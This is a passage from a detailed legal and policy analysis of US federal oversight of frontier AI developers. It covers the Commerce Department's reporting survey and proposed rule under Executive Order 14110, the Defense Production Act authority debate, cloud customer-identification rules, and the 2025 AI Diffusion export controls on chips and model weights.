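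The public learned very little else. BIS does not appear to have published the questionnaire, the names or number of the companies that received it, or the deadline for answering. The questionnaire for the 2011 telecommunications survey, by contrast, is publicly available.

The best evidence of what BIS asked is indirect and comes from a letter about its later proposal by SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies. SIIA's suggested improvements to "certain survey questions" imply that BIS had asked for benchmark scores and the results of dangerous-capability tests, and had asked about "pausing" development or deployment and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA thought it would often be better to ask whether a company had the right safety measures in place than to focus on a pause. It also pointed out that outside evaluators are not usually in a position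 to decide whether a model is fit for release.

If this reading is right, the survey was quite different from most of BIS's earlier ones, which focused on topics such as suppliers, finances and production. A question about when a company would stop training a model is closer to what a safety regulator would ask.

### The proposed rule

The order required information "on an ongoing basis," which a single survey could not provide. On September 9, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a proposed rule that would make the reporting regular. In its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS described the January survey as a "pilot." The public had until October 11 to comment.

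BIS proposed adding a section to its regulations on industry surveys. On the 15th of every January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS to report any covered training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days to respond but could ask for longer. The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions or review the answers.

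A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting, so one planned training run would keep it reporting for about two years. The six-month look-ahead also mattered, because a 58-day run could start and finish between two reporting dates. The company would have to report such a run in advance unless it decided on the run at short notice.

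The questions would cover the order's three subjects of training, weights and red-team results. BIS added a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models or to national security risks. Its notice presented this category as a requirement of the order, but section 4.2(a) does not include it. The addition would have let BIS ask about almost any safety matter without changing the rule.

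BIS also adjusted the thresholds:

| Threshold | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters: speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, "without sparsity" |
| Clusters: network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
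| Clusters: location | A single data center | No such condition |

The proposal's words "without sparsity" clarified that companies would ignore the doubled speed chipmakers often advertise for calculations that skip zeros. The requirement for a faster network would have excluded some clusters. Dropping the single-site condition could have brought in others, if a company linked several data centers closely enough to train one model across them.

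The proposal also changed the threshold for models, from all the computing used to train a model in the order to a "training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a model's behavior, but did not explain whether companies had to add up the computing from separate rounds. Because developers often train a model in several stages, this could have determined whether they had to report.

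BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies." It put their combined reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report.

This was a lot by the standards of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A 2025 BIS paperwork filing, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, gives an average of 11 hours for a company to complete one of the bureau's surveys. The cost was small, though. At the filing's rate of $57.78 an hour for a respondent's time, 5,000 hours come to about $289,000 a year for the whole industry. AI engineers and lawyers cost more per hour, but even several times that total would be minor for companies able to train models of this size.

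### What the commenters wanted

The business groups mostly accepted that there would be reports and argued about the details, mainly the quarterly schedule. SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year, as did CCIA (2024), an association of computer and internet companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked for annual reports. All three thought BIS's estimate of 333 hours was too low. The Chamber said a report would need work from lawyers and from the people who run the data centers, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand. None of the groups offered its own figure, so it's hard to tell how far off BIS was.

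CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. It found the definition of a training run unclear and requested a list of activities that companies would not have to report. Both CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company had to keep describing a cluster it had already reported and was still running.

Critics and supporters of the rule largely agreed about security. BIS had proposed to collect some of the industry's most valuable secrets by email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately would not help if an intruder got into the inbox. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). The business groups also wanted assurance that nobody could obtain the reports through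 a public-records request.

SIIA and CCIA noted that companies measure computing power in different ways, and suggested that BIS follow principles drawn up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds at all. Omaar also asked BIS to adjust the reports for open-source models to avoid putting them at a disadvantage. The Center for AI Policy supported computing power as an interim test that BIS should keep revising. This seems the more practical view, since a company can estimate its computing before training starts but can't yet measure the model's abilities.

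Some safety groups thought the schedule was too rigid and wanted more reporting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) recommended extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened, and a schedule based on how long large training runs usually take. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a way for individual employees and third parties to report voluntarily. That would have addressed a weakness in the whole design, since BIS would otherwise hear about a model's dangers only from the company that had built it.

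### No final rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never issued a final rule. AGORA, a tracker of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not finalized in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry based on a copy from November 2024. A final rule would have added Executive Order 14110 to the legal authorities listed at the top of BIS's survey regulations, but the copy on BIS's website cites only the DPA and the 2012 order that delegated its survey powers.

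President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A further order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

BIS proposed the rule more than seven months after the January survey, which left about three months between the end of the comment period and the change of president. Finishing the rule in that time was possible, but the schedule was tight because the agency had to answer the comments and design a secure way to collect the data.

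The separate survey of biological models probably never happened either. In its 2025 filing, BIS listed the five survey-based assessments it had conducted since its previous clearance. One was a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment," presumably the January 2024 survey. The others covered pharmaceutical ingredients, influenza vaccines, older types of chips, and microelectronics.

### What happened to the answers

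The main official account of compliance is one sentence in an October 2024 press release from the U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department wrote that the companies "have notified" it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters. So at least some companies reported, and together their reports covered all the main subjects.

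Almost nothing else is public. The public record does not show how many companies answered, how complete their answers were, or whether any company refused or faced a penalty. It also does not show whether a report ever led officials to warn a company, question a release or change a policy, though they may have done some of this in private. The DPA's confidentiality rule protects what companies submit, but it would not have stopped BIS from publishing the blank questionnaire or a count of the replies.

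It's also doubtful that reporting was ever "ongoing," as the order required. Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the survey would have reported any changes "since the survey," which suggests that BIS had not been asking for regular updates. If so, a company that planned a new training run in the summer of 2024 may not have been asked to report it.

BIS normally delivers a final report within 12 to 18 months of the request for an assessment. For the AI survey, that would probably have been in 2025, after Trump revoked the order. No public version of the report appears to exist.

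In the same filing, BIS estimated that its entire survey program would cost the government $576,876 a year, assuming that four employees would work on up to three assessments at once. Four employees are very few to judge red-team results and security plans from up to 15 advanced technology companies every three months, though BIS may have had other people to read the AI reports, and other agencies could have helped. The Center for AI Policy warned in its comment that the reports would be of little use without enough resources and good communication between departments. It suggested regular meetings between BIS and the Defense Department's AI office.

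### What a report could do

In an interview carried in January 2024 by Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, White House adviser Ben Buchanan said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release and that "companies need to meet that bar." But section 4.2 required companies only to report their test results, not to pass the tests, wait for a reply or get approval. If a report had shown that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company could still have released the model the next day without violating section 4.2.

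To stop the release, officials would have had to persuade the company or find a different legal power. The reports could have helped them do this. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, a law-firm note, observed that the reports would give the government advance notice of activities it might want to restrict from export to China. BIS, which would have received the reports, also runs export controls and could have acted on that notice. A company might reasonably have worried about this when deciding how much to write in an open-ended answer.

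BIS described the purpose differently in its notice, explaining that the armed forces and their suppliers would increasingly depend on these models. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were building them, how reliable they were, and whether hackers could disable or manipulate them. It could then decide whether to stimulate the development of particular kinds of model. In another law-firm note, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, Wilson Sonsini read this as a hint of possible government funding. On this account, the reports would help with industrial planning, as BIS surveys traditionally had, and safety mattered because the military can't rely on a model that fails unpredictably. But BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities that terrorists or foreign governments might use, and that concern applied to models the Pentagon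 would never buy.

The DPA's confidentiality rule covered the reports, so they also could not put much public pressure on a company. Researchers, customers and competitors would not have known if a company had reported an alarming test result or had reported no tests.

By October 2024, Commerce's AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST, had begun testing major models before release under separate agreements with two leading developers. These agreements let government experts examine the models themselves, while the training reports gave them only the developers' accounts.

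The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but cautioned that reporting was "no guarantee that companies will act responsibly," since a company under commercial pressure could report honestly and still release a model too soon. It wanted mandatory safety measures or clearer legal liability, and it urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. Congress had not acted on either proposal by the time Biden left office.

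## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reports

Section 4.2 of Biden's order compelled private companies to act, so it needed authority from a statute. Morrison Foerster did not try to answer whether the DPA gave enough authority, but expected the question to get a lot of attention in the months after the order. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups soon questioned the order's legality, according to Bullock and colleagues. They thought the public objections were "legally dubious" but considered the use of the act unusual and potentially troubling.

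The objections came mainly from three sources. In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states, led by Utah's Sean Reyes, attacked the order in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. In March, four think-tank fellows, three of them critics, testified before a House subcommittee (U.S. House of Representatives, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Mehra (2025) made the most detailed legal case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University.

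### An act about production

The most common objection was that the DPA is meant to boost production. According to a press release from the Utah Attorney General, the attorneys general argued that the law lets a president order materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology. At the hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute quoted their complaint that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything."

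Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the argument more carefully. He told the subcommittee that the act addresses threats to industry's ability to supply what national defense needs. He saw no such threat because American companies led the world in AI. Even if there had been one, he said, the reports would have added paperwork containing commercial secrets without producing more AI.

Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding the components. They cite a 2018 study in which BIS used section 705 to examine the supply chain for the Air Force's C-17 transport plane. More than 10 pages of the study cover what suppliers paid for physical security and cybersecurity.

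Section 705 does not require a shortage before the government can ask questions, although Chilson also assumes that it does. Title III subsidies normally depend on a shortage, but section 705 allows studies of industry's "capabilities" to support national defense, and those capabilities may turn out to be excellent.

The critics were also wrong about the history. BIS had used the act to collect information for years, as in its 2011 telecommunications survey. Yet when Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the act to extract information rather than encourage production, Thierer and Chilson both said they knew of no earlier case.

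The production argument would be much stronger against an order that delayed or blocked a model's release, which the reporting requirement did not do.

### No war and no emergency

Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, objected that the country was not at war and that AI, if it was an emergency at all, was not a temporary one. The DPA's reputation as a law for wars and emergencies encourages this objection. Even the law firm Morrison Foerster described Biden as relying on "emergency and war powers."

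The text of the act weighs against Mace's argument. Bullock and colleagues point out that section 705 does not require a national emergency. The act's definitions describe the domestic industrial base as the suppliers who would meet defense needs "during peacetime, national emergency, or war." Congress also stated such requirements where it wanted them. Under section 708, which covers voluntary agreements between companies, the president must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. Section 705 has no similar requirement.

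Mace also complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset," since AI would not go away. That is a reasonable policy concern, but the powers did have a legal sunset because Section 705 depended on the DPA, which was due to expire in September 2025.

Mehra makes a different version of the objection, arguing that the act covers existing crises and foreseeable emergencies, while Biden was preparing for speculative ones. Mehra considers Biden's use of the act to plan for future pandemics unlawful for the same reason. This reading is hard to reconcile with the act's definition of national defense, which includes "emergency preparedness activities." Preparing for an emergency usually means acting before anyone knows whether it will happen.

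### "The enforcement or the administration of this Act"

Section 705 ties information collection to enforcing or administering the DPA, and Mehra reads this as a real limit. On this reading, the information has to help the government do something else the act provides for, such as securing goods the military needs. Mehra thinks the training reports would mainly have helped officials design future AI regulation, which is not one of the act's purposes.

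Part of this argument rests on the wrong passages of the order. Mehra links the reports to aims such as labeling AI-generated content and preventing fraud, discrimination and the displacement of workers. Those aims come from the opening sections, which introduced an order covering many areas of policy. Section 4.2 was about models that might pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and the order describes that risk in wording that closely resembles the DPA's definition of critical infrastructure.

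Bullock and colleagues think the section requires, at most, that the information be relevant to national defense as the act defines it. They note that a White House council's 2022 list of technologies that might matter to national security included "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI." They doubt that a court would find the security flaws of a dangerous new technology irrelevant to a law meant to promote national security.

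The act probably allowed most of the questions, but some fit it better than others. Whether a thief could steal a model's weights, or whether the armed forces could rely on the model, clearly relates to industry's ability to support defense. Whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon has no clear connection to that ability, so the government would probably have had to rely on the "homeland security" part of the act's definition of national defense. BIS's later proposal to collect "other information" about safety and reliability would have been the hardest part to defend, because it could cover questions unrelated to defense. A court could have upheld most of the questionnaire and rejected the rest.

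Mehra proposes three tests for a lawful order: a concrete "nexus" with national defense, a specific threat, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. The first comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals-court decision about an order President Clinton had issued under federal purchasing law. The court struck down the order because it conflicted with labor law, so the case supports a nexus test less strongly than the brief suggests.

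Mehra also concedes that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. He recommends, as one lawful use of the act, requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks. That would go further than section 4.2, which did not require companies to run any tests. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the purpose a president gives, and Biden's lawyers might have answered much of Mehra's objection by writing a narrower explanation.

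### One survey or a permanent duty

Bullock and colleagues raise the difficulty that Biden's order required information "on an ongoing basis," whereas earlier surveys had captured an industry at a particular time. They call the ongoing requirement unusual, and they also cite Bush's 1992 statement, which they acknowledge is not legally binding.

The wording of section 705 mostly favors the government. It lets the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as may be appropriate, and do so "by regulation," the normal way to impose a continuing duty. Nothing in the section limits the government to requiring one report from each company.

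Two of the Act's safeguards fit a single inquiry better than a permanent program. The first requires officials to define an inquiry's scope in advance. They could do that once for a permanent program, but the definition would mean less as the questions became more open-ended. The second bars officials from asking for data that the government already has, which might have become a problem once the government's AI Safety Institute was testing models. A company could then have argued that officials already had some of the data BIS was asking for.

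History could also weaken the government's case, because courts are suspicious when an agency finds a new power in an old law. But a company that sued in 2024 would have had trouble making this argument, since BIS had sent out only one survey by then.

### Speech and trade secrets

Critics at the hearing worried about what officials would do with the answers. Thierer warned of "jawboning," meaning informal government pressure on companies over their products' output. Chilson thought people might stop using AI tools to say things the government disliked. Fox News reported a related warning from the attorneys general that the order would serve "partisan purposes," partly by making designers prove that their systems could deal with disinformation.

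The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts about their products, but they are stricter when it requires companies to express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the requirement probably forced companies to take positions on contested political questions.

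Under section 4.2, companies would mostly give the government facts about security and test results, in confidence. Section 4.2 did not list disinformation among its subjects. The January survey's apparent question about pausing development is more open to a speech challenge, since a company's answer would partly be an opinion about acceptable risk. Even so, a challenge would probably have removed only a few questions from the survey.

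Trade secrets raise a separate constitutional issue. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep secret. The ruling did not stop agencies from demanding such data. Section 705 also makes it a crime to willfully disclose confidential answers without authorization, with the same maximum penalties as for a company's refusal to provide them.

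Criminal penalties do not stop foreign hackers, though. Mace reminded the witnesses that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. Mace also quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who had warned that the reports would give adversaries a "target list" of American computing clusters. The risk of hacking was one of the best practical arguments against the reports, but it has little to do with whether the DPA allowed them.

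### Three Supreme Court decisions

Mehra also suggested that a court might apply the major questions doctrine. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) base pollution limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." The EPA had usually taken this to mean equipment or methods that made a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits that coal plant owners could meet only by producing less power or switching to cleaner sources. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress had not clearly given the agency power to move the whole country away from coal.

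Under the doctrine, a court first looks at the power's economic and political significance and at whether an agency has used it before. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that the Court is especially wary when an agency discovers "an unheralded power" in an old statute. If the case is major, the government must then show clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute.

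*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) changed how courts read statutes in ordinary cases. Fishing companies had challenged a Commerce Department rule that made them pay for the observers on their boats. The Court ended *Chevron* deference, the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. But Congress can still leave a choice to officials, and the Court gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that allows them flexibility.

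The third decision came in February 2026, after Biden's order had been revoked. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law uses nine verbs to describe what a president may do, such as "investigate," "block" and "prohibit," and that none of them covers raising revenue. No president before Trump had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's almost 50 years.

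The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it and rejected any exception for emergencies. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough, so the part of the opinion about the doctrine is not binding. The three dissenters, led by Brett Kavanaugh, would not apply the doctrine to foreign-affairs statutes. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous."

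The decision gives some indication of whether the doctrine applies to presidents as well as agencies, a question Mehra left open. Three justices applied the doctrine directly to a president's own use of a statute, and the dissenters' main objection was about foreign affairs.

### A duty to report and a duty to get a license

A future president might want to go further than Biden and require developers to get a license before releasing a model. The table shows how the three decisions apply to both a duty to report and a duty to get a license.

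| Decision | Duty to report | Duty to get a license before release |
|---|---|---|
| *West Virginia v. EPA* | Probably not major: at most 15 companies, at a small cost to each | Probably major: officials could keep an important industry's products off the market |
| *Loper Bright* | Judges decide what section 705 means, but "appropriate, in his discretion" leaves the president room within its limits | Judges would not defer to the government's view that an old power to collect information or allocate materials includes licensing |
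| *Learning Resources* | Reports are on section 705's list of powers | Licenses are not on the list, and approving a release is a different kind of act from asking about it |

In an earlier major questions case, Roberts cited the $430 billion of student debt that Biden had tried to cancel. BIS's estimate of the reporting burden works out at about $289,000 a year, less than a millionth of that. Mehra argued that the real costs could be significant, since companies might need new staff and might delay products, but gave no figure. Even if BIS's estimate was 100 times too low, the reports would have cost some of the world's richest companies about $29 million a year in total.

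Mehra's evidence of political significance is better. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, and Chilson told the subcommittee that Congress was considering 28. Representative Gerald Connolly, a Democrat, argued instead that Congress's failure to act had left a vacuum for the president to fill. That argument may work politically, but it is a weak legal defense, because a court has less reason to think Congress settled the matter in 1950 if Congress is still debating whether to regulate AI. This objection would count much more against a licensing requirement than against a reporting requirement, which leaves the main decisions about AI to Congress.

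The wording of the two statutes also makes a DPA license harder to defend. IEEPA lets a president act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise." Section 705 of the DPA lets a president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." Congress mentioned licenses in IEEPA but not in section 705, where "or otherwise" refers to other ways of collecting information.

Officials who wanted to require a license would probably turn to Title I instead. Bullock and colleagues imagine the government rationing chips, or ordering companies that did not meet its conditions to put other work ahead of frontier models. The broad wording of Title I gives both ideas some basis. But a president would be using powers meant to speed up production in order to slow it down, and all three of the Court's decisions suggest that judges would be skeptical.

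Courts have also long been more willing to let the government demand information than prohibit conduct. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), decided seven months before Truman signed the DPA, the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from companies. It required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too vague, and that the information be reasonably relevant. The January 2024 survey would probably have passed that test, but a court would still have had to decide whether the survey was within the government's authority, which depends on the disputed phrase "enforcement or administration."

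### What the public could see

Section 709 of the DPA exempts regulations made under it from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act but imposes similar ones. An agency must publish its regulation, accept comments for at least 30 days, consider all of them, and respond in writing when it issues the final version. It can issue a temporary regulation without waiting for comments if it finds "urgent and compelling circumstances," but it must publish that finding and take comments before making the regulation final.

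So the exemption reduces openness less than it may seem to. It mainly removes the public's right to petition for changes and the usual 30-day wait before a final rule takes effect. BIS followed the DPA's procedure for its September 2024 proposal, accepting comments for the minimum 30 days.

The exemption also leaves room for judicial review, because it covers the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on how agencies make rules, and those on judicial review are in a later chapter. A company would probably have more ways to challenge a DPA reporting rule than an export control, because Congress exempted export controls from the act's judicial review provisions as well as its rulemaking provisions. Until 1992, the exemption for the DPA covered all "functions" under that law and nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act, according to a note to the U.S. Code reproduced by the customs-law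 website CustomsMobile.

The gap in openness comes from section 705, which lets the president collect information by regulation "or otherwise." BIS could therefore send companies a compulsory questionnaire without first issuing a regulation, as it did in January 2024. Section 709 requires public comment only on regulations, so the public could not comment on the questions before companies had to answer them. The first open debate about the reports came more than seven months later. This was probably lawful, but it did not help the order's legitimacy. Thierer told the subcommittee that the attorneys general had called the process "opaque and undemocratic" and had asked Commerce to explain it.

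### Why no court decided

Nobody had sued over section 4.2 by July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues, and nobody appears to have done so before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No court has ruled on whether section 705 allows the government to require reports on AI training.

The 20 states that objected most loudly were in a poor position to sue, because a plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury and the states did not have to file any reports. The companies had to file, but they had little to gain from a lawsuit. Reporting took little effort, and several of the largest developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks. Section 707 also protects anyone who complies with a DPA order from liability for doing so, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company that refused would have risked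 prosecution and a public fight over why it did not want to share its safety tests.

The government could have brought the question to court itself. If a company ignores a subpoena under section 705, officials can ask a federal judge to enforce it, and the company can then argue that the demand is unlawful. There is no public sign that BIS ever needed to go to court.

At the hearing, Mace asked whether a president could use the same reasoning to demand sensitive plans from companies in any emerging field. Chilson replied that the order offered "no limiting principle" and that he expected others to follow its example. The survey may make such demands easier to defend, because courts applying the major questions doctrine ask whether a claimed power is new, and a later president who sends AI developers a DPA questionnaire can say that the government has done it before.

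## Export controls reach model weights and cloud customers, 2024 and 2025

The training reports were aimed at companies developing models with their own chips. They gave officials little information about foreign developers who rented American chips over the internet, and did nothing to stop a finished model from going abroad. The Biden administration tried to fill these gaps with trade powers. In January 2024 it proposed a rule for cloud providers, and a year later it issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and the weights of some models. BIS apparently never finished the cloud rule, and it never enforced the licensing system.

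### Identifying cloud customers

The cloud proposal rested on orders from two presidents. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. It used IEEPA to make American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers were, because hackers had been renting American servers to attack American targets, then moving to other servers before investigators could identify them. Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the effort to AI training runs and foreign resellers of American cloud services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two orders in its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

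Each provider would have had to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It would then have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and of any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run similar checks. BIS let companies choose their own methods and did not require them to collect national identification numbers, which it thought would be too burdensome.

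A provider would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. BIS's examples included finding software flaws and generating disinformation. The proposal left the technical threshold to later notices, although Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The provider's report would have identified the customer and disclosed the training run, but it would not have had to include safety test results.

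The proposal went further than the training reports by allowing the Secretary of Commerce, after an investigation, to bar or restrict cloud accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious activity, or for customers in a country where such activity was common. Companies that broke the rule would have faced civil or criminal penalties under IEEPA. BIS estimated that the proposal could affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, though it got the higher number by counting every telecommunications reseller in the country.

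Cloud companies don't usually inspect what their customers are computing. The i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting and internet companies, asked BIS in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would have made compliance much easier, but customers could have lied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order, arguing that identity checks were costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective against large-scale abuse.

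The Chamber's last point is stronger for hacking than for AI training. A hacker needs one cheap server for a few days and can rent it under a false name, but someone training a frontier model needs thousands of chips for months, and a provider is likely to know a good deal about a customer that size.

The identity checks kept their legal basis after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, because his own 2021 order was still in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) listed the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version since.

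### Three groups of countries

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), its three main parts were a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, an expanded program for approving data centers, and a new control on model weights.

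The October 2022 controls targeted China. The new rule required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan | No cap for companies based there | Companies based there could receive them without an individual license, on conditions |
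| Most of the world | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates | A cap for each country, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centers | License required, usually refused |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | License required, usually refused | License required, usually refused |

BIS set the caps in "total processing performance," a measure of computing power calculated in much the same way as the 2022 score. Each country in the middle group could receive chips totaling 790 million points through 2027. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 990 × 16 = 15,840, and the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,840). Each year, a buyer could also order up to about 1,700 H100s that did not count toward its country's cap.

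Fifty thousand chips would have been enough for universities and businesses in most countries, but not for a country that wanted to host several of the largest data centers. Operators of those data centers needed approval from BIS. An American cloud company with the broadest approval could build in the middle group without counting against a country's cap, but it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. These percentages had more to do with where the AI industry would be located than with whether a particular buyer could be trusted.

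### A control on model weights

The rule also contained the first export controls on AI models, as the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) noted. BIS created an entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through an app or online service. The entry controlled the transfer of the weights, so a developer could still let people abroad send questions to a model running in the United States.

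To stop foreign companies from getting around the control by using American chips to make the weights abroad, BIS also extended it to some weights produced that way. It told cloud providers to treat certain training runs for foreign customers as a warning sign. A provider that saw the sign had to check whether the finished weights could lawfully go to the customer's country. This partly overlapped with the cloud proposal, but it gave the provider a reason to stop the transfer as well as report it.

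Models with published weights were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open ones. The argument for these exemptions is much the same as for the older one covering published software. In addition, American regulators can't recall a model that a Chinese company has published.

Because the rule exempted open models, a developer would need a license to send its weights to one bank in India but not to post them online for everyone, including the Chinese military. BIS thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model above the threshold. The control therefore depended on leading companies continuing to keep their best models closed for commercial reasons. It would also narrow automatically as open models improved.

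### From a license condition to a security standard

The rule also set detailed security requirements for data centers overseas, which Congress had never written into a statute. BIS got there in several steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department list sensitive items and require a license to export them.
2. BIS put advanced chips on the list and required a license for nearly every destination, so a foreign data center could not get many of them without permission.
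3. It offered a way around individual licenses. Companies that qualified as "validated end users" could receive chips under a general approval. This program dated from 2007, and BIS had extended it to data centers in 2024.
4. It attached conditions to that approval. Operators had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff vetting and suppliers, and report regularly to BIS. The cybersecurity standard was based on the strictest level of FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services to handle federal data.
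5. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its approval, and with it the supply of new chips.

At the end of this process, a company in Malaysia or Brazil would be following an American government security standard in its own data center, under a statute with no provisions on how to run one. The company could refuse, but few alternatives to American-designed chips were available in large numbers.

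This is conversion, in the terms used earlier, and it isn't obviously improper. Congress gave the department broad power over licenses, and officials have long attached conditions to them. A condition that protects a controlled chip from theft is clearly connected to controlling its export. That connection is harder to show for the 7 percent limit, or for conditions about the models that customers train. Because the act limits court review of export controls, a company would also have had trouble challenging a condition as arbitrary.

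The Bureau of Industry and Security published the conditions and asked for comments. According to its web page *Advanced Compute Resources*, companies had 120 days to comply, and a year for three paragraphs of the data-center requirements.

### What chip makers, cloud firms and allies objected to

Nvidia called the rule misguided the day it came out and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. It argued that the controls would cover technology already in ordinary gaming computers and would weaken American companies without making anyone safer. Oracle, which was building data centers around the world, warned that the rule would hand much of the global market to Chinese competitors.

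The European Commission objected to the country groups. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 close partners, even though companies are supposed to be able to build anywhere in the EU's single market. Poland was left out despite being a NATO ally.

Biden officials replied that most orders were too small for the caps to apply, and that a country in the middle group could double its cap by agreeing to security commitments with the United States. Commerce Secretary Raimondo pointed to the 120-day comment period and said the next administration might make changes.

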